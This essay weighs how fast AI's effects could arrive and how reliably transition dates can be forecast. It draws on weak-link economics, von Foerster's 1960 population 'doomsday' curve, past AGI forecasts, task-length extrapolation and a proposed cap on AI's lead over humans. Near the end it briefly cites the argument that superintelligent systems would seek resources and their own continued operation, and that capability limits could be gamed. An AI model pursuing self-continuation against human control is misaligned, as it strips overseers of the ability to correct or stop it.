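Even a very fast rise in capability might change the world slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. They call AI transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's November tests fit that description, and Kapoor said the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, Newsroom America reports.

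In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical reason to expect a gradual transition. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Hospitals, courts and schools may need to make similar changes before they can use much of what AI can do.

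Economists reach a similar conclusion from the idea of "weak links". If producing something requires many tasks, the slowest limits output, however fast the others become. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI takes over a fraction s of the work at no cost, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law applied to an economy.

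| Share of work automated | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put weak links into a model of the American economy and set its parameters using the historical record of automation. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The result depends on future automation resembling past automation, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny.

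Weak links delay the change but do not make it gradual. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles output, just as automating the first half of the economy did. If AI took over another 2% of the original work every year, the first doubling would take 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Output would follow a hyperbola even though automation was steady, and it would grow without limit unless some tasks stayed with people. If 5% of the work always needed a person, because of law, preference or difficulty, output would level off at 20 times its starting level.

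The usual reply to both arguments is that the AI sector could change first. An AI company can adopt a new model the day the model finishes training, without retraining teachers or rebuilding hospital wards. It does most of its work on computers and has fewer weak links than the wider economy. Capability might therefore advance rapidly inside a few laboratories while national statistics barely changed, and the rest of the world might encounter the result all at once. Slow institutions would then make the change more surprising, because people would see so little of it beforehand.

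That reply seems right about the order of events, but AI companies have weak links too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The engineers themselves estimated a gain of about fourfold, and METR found the company's models improving only about twice as fast as before. The figures cover somewhat different periods, but most of the gain in writing code evidently doesn't carry over into faster progress. AI is less good at the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and judging their results, and progress could speed up abruptly if models learned to do that too.

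## Can the transition be dated, or the world after it foreseen?

One singularity with a date attached has already failed to arrive. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

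N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people in year t. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, like the ones Solomonoff and Moravec later derived for computers. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a mechanism by which each increase in population would make the next one faster. Crowding slows the growth of most species, but people can communicate, so a larger population might cooperate better and live better. The researchers imagined people so closely linked that humanity would act almost as a single player in a game against nature.

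| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | 20% |

The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. By either account, the formula predicted the population well for more than thirty years.

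The growth rate behind those totals had departed from the formula much earlier. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, faster than the formula required, which put the real population ahead. Between 1974 and 1997 it grew by only about 1.7% a year, while the formula required 2.5%, but the early lead hid the shortfall for about two decades. By the end of 2025, the formula implied a population doubling every six months (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The actual population is now around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and many countries worry about having too few births.

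The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, or 2021 to 2032. Even if the population becomes infinite at the end of that range, and the other numbers stay the same, the formula gives about 18 billion people for 2022, which is far too many.

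### What the authors expected

Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the whole prediction was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha knew von Foerster and discussed the doomsday paper with him. In Rocha's account, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene, and wanted to show that you can't predict an adaptive system from past data. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

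The paper supports most of this. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. This would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. But the authors thought such a mechanism would be extraordinarily hard to establish, so they seem to have been urging action more than predicting it. The birth rate did halve, from about five children per woman in 1960 to a present average of 2.2, according to Hart (2026) in *News just in*.

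This is a limited warning to anyone who extrapolates AI progress. The forecast drew on two thousand years of data and still failed when people's behavior changed. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that an observer in Charlemagne's time could have predicted the date to within 300 years, one in Elizabeth I's time to within 110, and one in Napoleon's to within 30. These estimates converged on a date when the predicted event would not happen, so a narrowing range of forecasts may show only that the forecasters share a model.

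The failure doesn't show that the corresponding loop in AI will break. The population curve depended on prosperity leading people to have more children, and eventually it stopped doing so. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could replace that link, because money could then buy researchers directly. An AI company that wants more copies has to buy chips, but it doesn't depend on people having more children. Money or electricity could still run short, and the returns to research could fall, so a forecaster has to explain why none of these would stop the loop.

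### The record of AI dates

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. When Vinge made his own forecast in 1993, he knew the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that results were thirty years away. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, so that it would be clear which years he meant.

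| Forecast | Predicted event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Merging of people and computers around 2045 | Open |

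Good's missed forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, since "more probable than not" allows for failure almost half the time. Vinge also said that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off in that way, and AI now does a good deal of design work. Vinge's wider range of dates looks much more reasonable today than it would have in 2010.

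A few famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the striking ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. A gap of about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is short enough for the prediction to matter, but they won't soon be proved wrong.

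This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it can't show that AI is still far away, since someone who always predicts it in twenty years will eventually be right. The usual gap of 15 to 25 years, counted from 2012, would give 2027 to 2037, which covers many of today's forecasts. Several current forecasts break the old pattern by naming dates only a year or two ahead, so they can soon be checked.

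### Surveys, markets and models

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the main forecasts as of early that year. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had central estimates in the 2030s, as did models based on the growth of compute. The latest large survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, had a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", down from 2060 in a survey one year earlier.

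The same survey put the "full automation of labor" in 2116. The first question was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was when they could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Much of the gap probably comes from wording. The review's explanation is that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and not adoption in both cases. They may have thought of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation" and of technical problems when they read "every task".

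Grace and colleagues also collected these answers in late 2023, before reasoning models and capable agents existed. Because the median can shift by 13 years from one survey to the next, the figures are better evidence of how unsettled expert opinion was than of when anything will happen, and the latest median is not a sound basis for planning.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts more often. Its successive dates have gone out and come back:

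- **April 2025.** The scenario had an intelligence explosion passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.
- **Around the end of 2025.** A rebuilt model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had.
- **Early 2026.** In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
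- **Later in 2026.** The next update, which came late, made the AI Futures Project's timelines slightly shorter.
- **November 2026.** *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update with the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

These dates don't all refer to the same event. A leading AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It could still need people to choose its research directions, so an intelligence explosion might follow soon, much later or never. The dates in a scenario also need not be anyone's median forecast, because a scenario describes one plausible course of events.

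Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and the project deserves credit for revising in both directions. But its central dates moved by years and back again within about nineteen months, so it seems reasonable to treat any one of them as uncertain by at least a few years.

### Extrapolating task length

Many recent forecasts rely on the length of task that AI agents can finish. The original version of the AI Futures Project's model, for instance, used METR's time horizons to set how much compute an Automated Coder would need, after adjusting for better algorithms. The simplest extrapolation needs only a starting horizon h, a target horizon H and a doubling time d. The wait is

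d × log₂(H/h)

Suppose that in November 2026 agents have a 50% chance of completing tasks of 40 hours, about a working week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so task length would have to double 5.6 times to reach it. The last row of the table assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
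| 7 months, METR's original estimate | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 3.6 months, the recent pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 3.6 months at first, then shrinking | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |

In the last case the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029, three years after the start. This is the same kind of curve as von Foerster's. An infinite horizon would mean only that agents succeeded at least half the time on tasks of any length, provided they were of the kind tested.

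Even large errors in the starting point shift the forecast date by relatively little. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range that equals about thirteen months of progress at the recent pace. In Naam's comparison, estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon. That gap would mean a delay of about eighteen months if the internal horizon grew equally fast, which nobody has shown. If the horizon for work inside companies grew at half the pace, the delay would keep increasing.

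Assuming a constant doubling time is riskier. METR's series covers models released since 2019, so a two-year forecast extends the data by more than a quarter of their length. Von Foerster and colleagues extended theirs by only 4%, and their forecast still failed. Compute and algorithms have both driven the rise in horizons, but compute can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely because of the cost of chips and power stations. Slower growth in compute could lengthen the doubling time, while AI research assistants could shorten it. Extending the trend line accounts for neither effect.

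Choosing the target is also difficult. A person who spends a year on a project learns from it, notices that the original question was wrong, and persuades other people to help. A series of self-contained software tasks may not test any of this, however long the tasks become. To measure a one-year horizon directly, testers would also have to find out how long people take on year-long tasks, which is slow and expensive. The measurements are therefore likely to be least reliable at the long horizons on which the forecasts depend.

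Extrapolation seems useful for guessing what agents will do on similar tasks over the next year or so. It is much less useful for dating superintelligence, because that date depends on what agents with a given horizon could do.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Knowing the date of the transition would not help anyone foresee what comes afterwards. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky's version of the argument for such a wall is that only someone who played chess as well as Deep Blue could predict its moves.

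That is true of the moves, but the result is easy to predict. Chess ratings convert a difference in strength into an expected score, counting a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher, the expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo system, a chess player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, 0.91 with a 400-point advantage, and 0.99 with an 800-point advantage. As the stronger player improves, a weak observer can predict the winner more reliably, even though the next move becomes harder to guess. The strong claim that nobody can predict anything beyond the horizon is therefore false, at least for chess.

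The prediction that the stronger player will win depends on knowing that the player wants to win. If a grandmaster is letting a child win, observers who know only the ratings will predict the wrong winner. The prediction also depends on the game and the position. Even a perfect player can't beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, or win at chess with a lone king against a queen. And knowing that two equally strong programs are both far better than people doesn't help predict which of them will win.

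The same reasoning gives some predictions about a world with superintelligence:

- **Results it wants and can achieve.** If a superintelligence wants to end malaria, and nothing of comparable power opposes it, malaria will probably end. People could expect this without knowing whether it would use a vaccine, a gene drive or something nobody has thought of.
- **Limits that apply to every mind.** A superintelligence would still face the speed of light and the unpredictability of chaotic systems.
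- **Means that serve many aims.** Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that systems with very different final goals would often want the same things along the way, such as resources and continued operation. This may allow some prediction even when the final aim is unknown, though a system that cared enough about obeying people might accept being switched off.

The first kind requires fairly exact knowledge of the system's aims, which developers' training and testing can't yet provide, while the second requires none. Confidence that many superintelligent minds would end disease rests partly on a prediction about their ability and partly on an assumption about what they would want. The assumption matters more as ability increases, because a more capable system is also more likely to achieve the wrong aims.

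Chess is also too tidy an example because a win leaves nothing behind except the score, so it rarely matters how the winner achieved it. The method matters more in other problems. Two ways of ending malaria might be equally effective, but one might destroy an ecosystem or give a single company control over medicine in half a continent. Knowing a system's main aim isn't enough to predict these side effects unless the system also gives them weight and people know how much.

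Vinge still made some predictions about the world beyond his wall. He predicted that competition would favour machines with fewer restrictions, because strict rules would make the machines less able, and that superhuman machines would be no more people's tools than people are the tools of rabbits. These are claims about incentives and relative power, much like predicting who will win a game. He thought people could not foresee what life among such minds would be like, and the chess example gives no reason to disagree.

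### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

If the horizon exists because machines have become much more capable than people, slowing the growth of that lead would let people foresee more of the future. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

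The proposal also shows why dates are conditional. If companies adopted such limits, a forecast based on the old pace would fail for the reason Rocha gives, because people would have responded to where the trend was going.

Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity to set a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended it. When Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on 4 December, he offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable while barely changing its perplexity.

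Kaplan's objections seem right, but they apply more to perplexity as a measure than to the idea of a limit. Perplexity is also a poor way to define human-level ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text less well than even fairly small models of the time. By that measure, AI passed people years ago, long before it could do most of their work, so a limit on AI's lead over people would need a different definition of human level.

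Von Foerster and colleagues thought that the right population level was a secondary matter and that the hard part was finding a way to maintain it. They could at least count people, whereas laboratories that wanted to hold AI at an agreed distance from human ability would first have to agree on how to measure that distance. A limit on one measure would give each laboratory a reason to advance on other measures.
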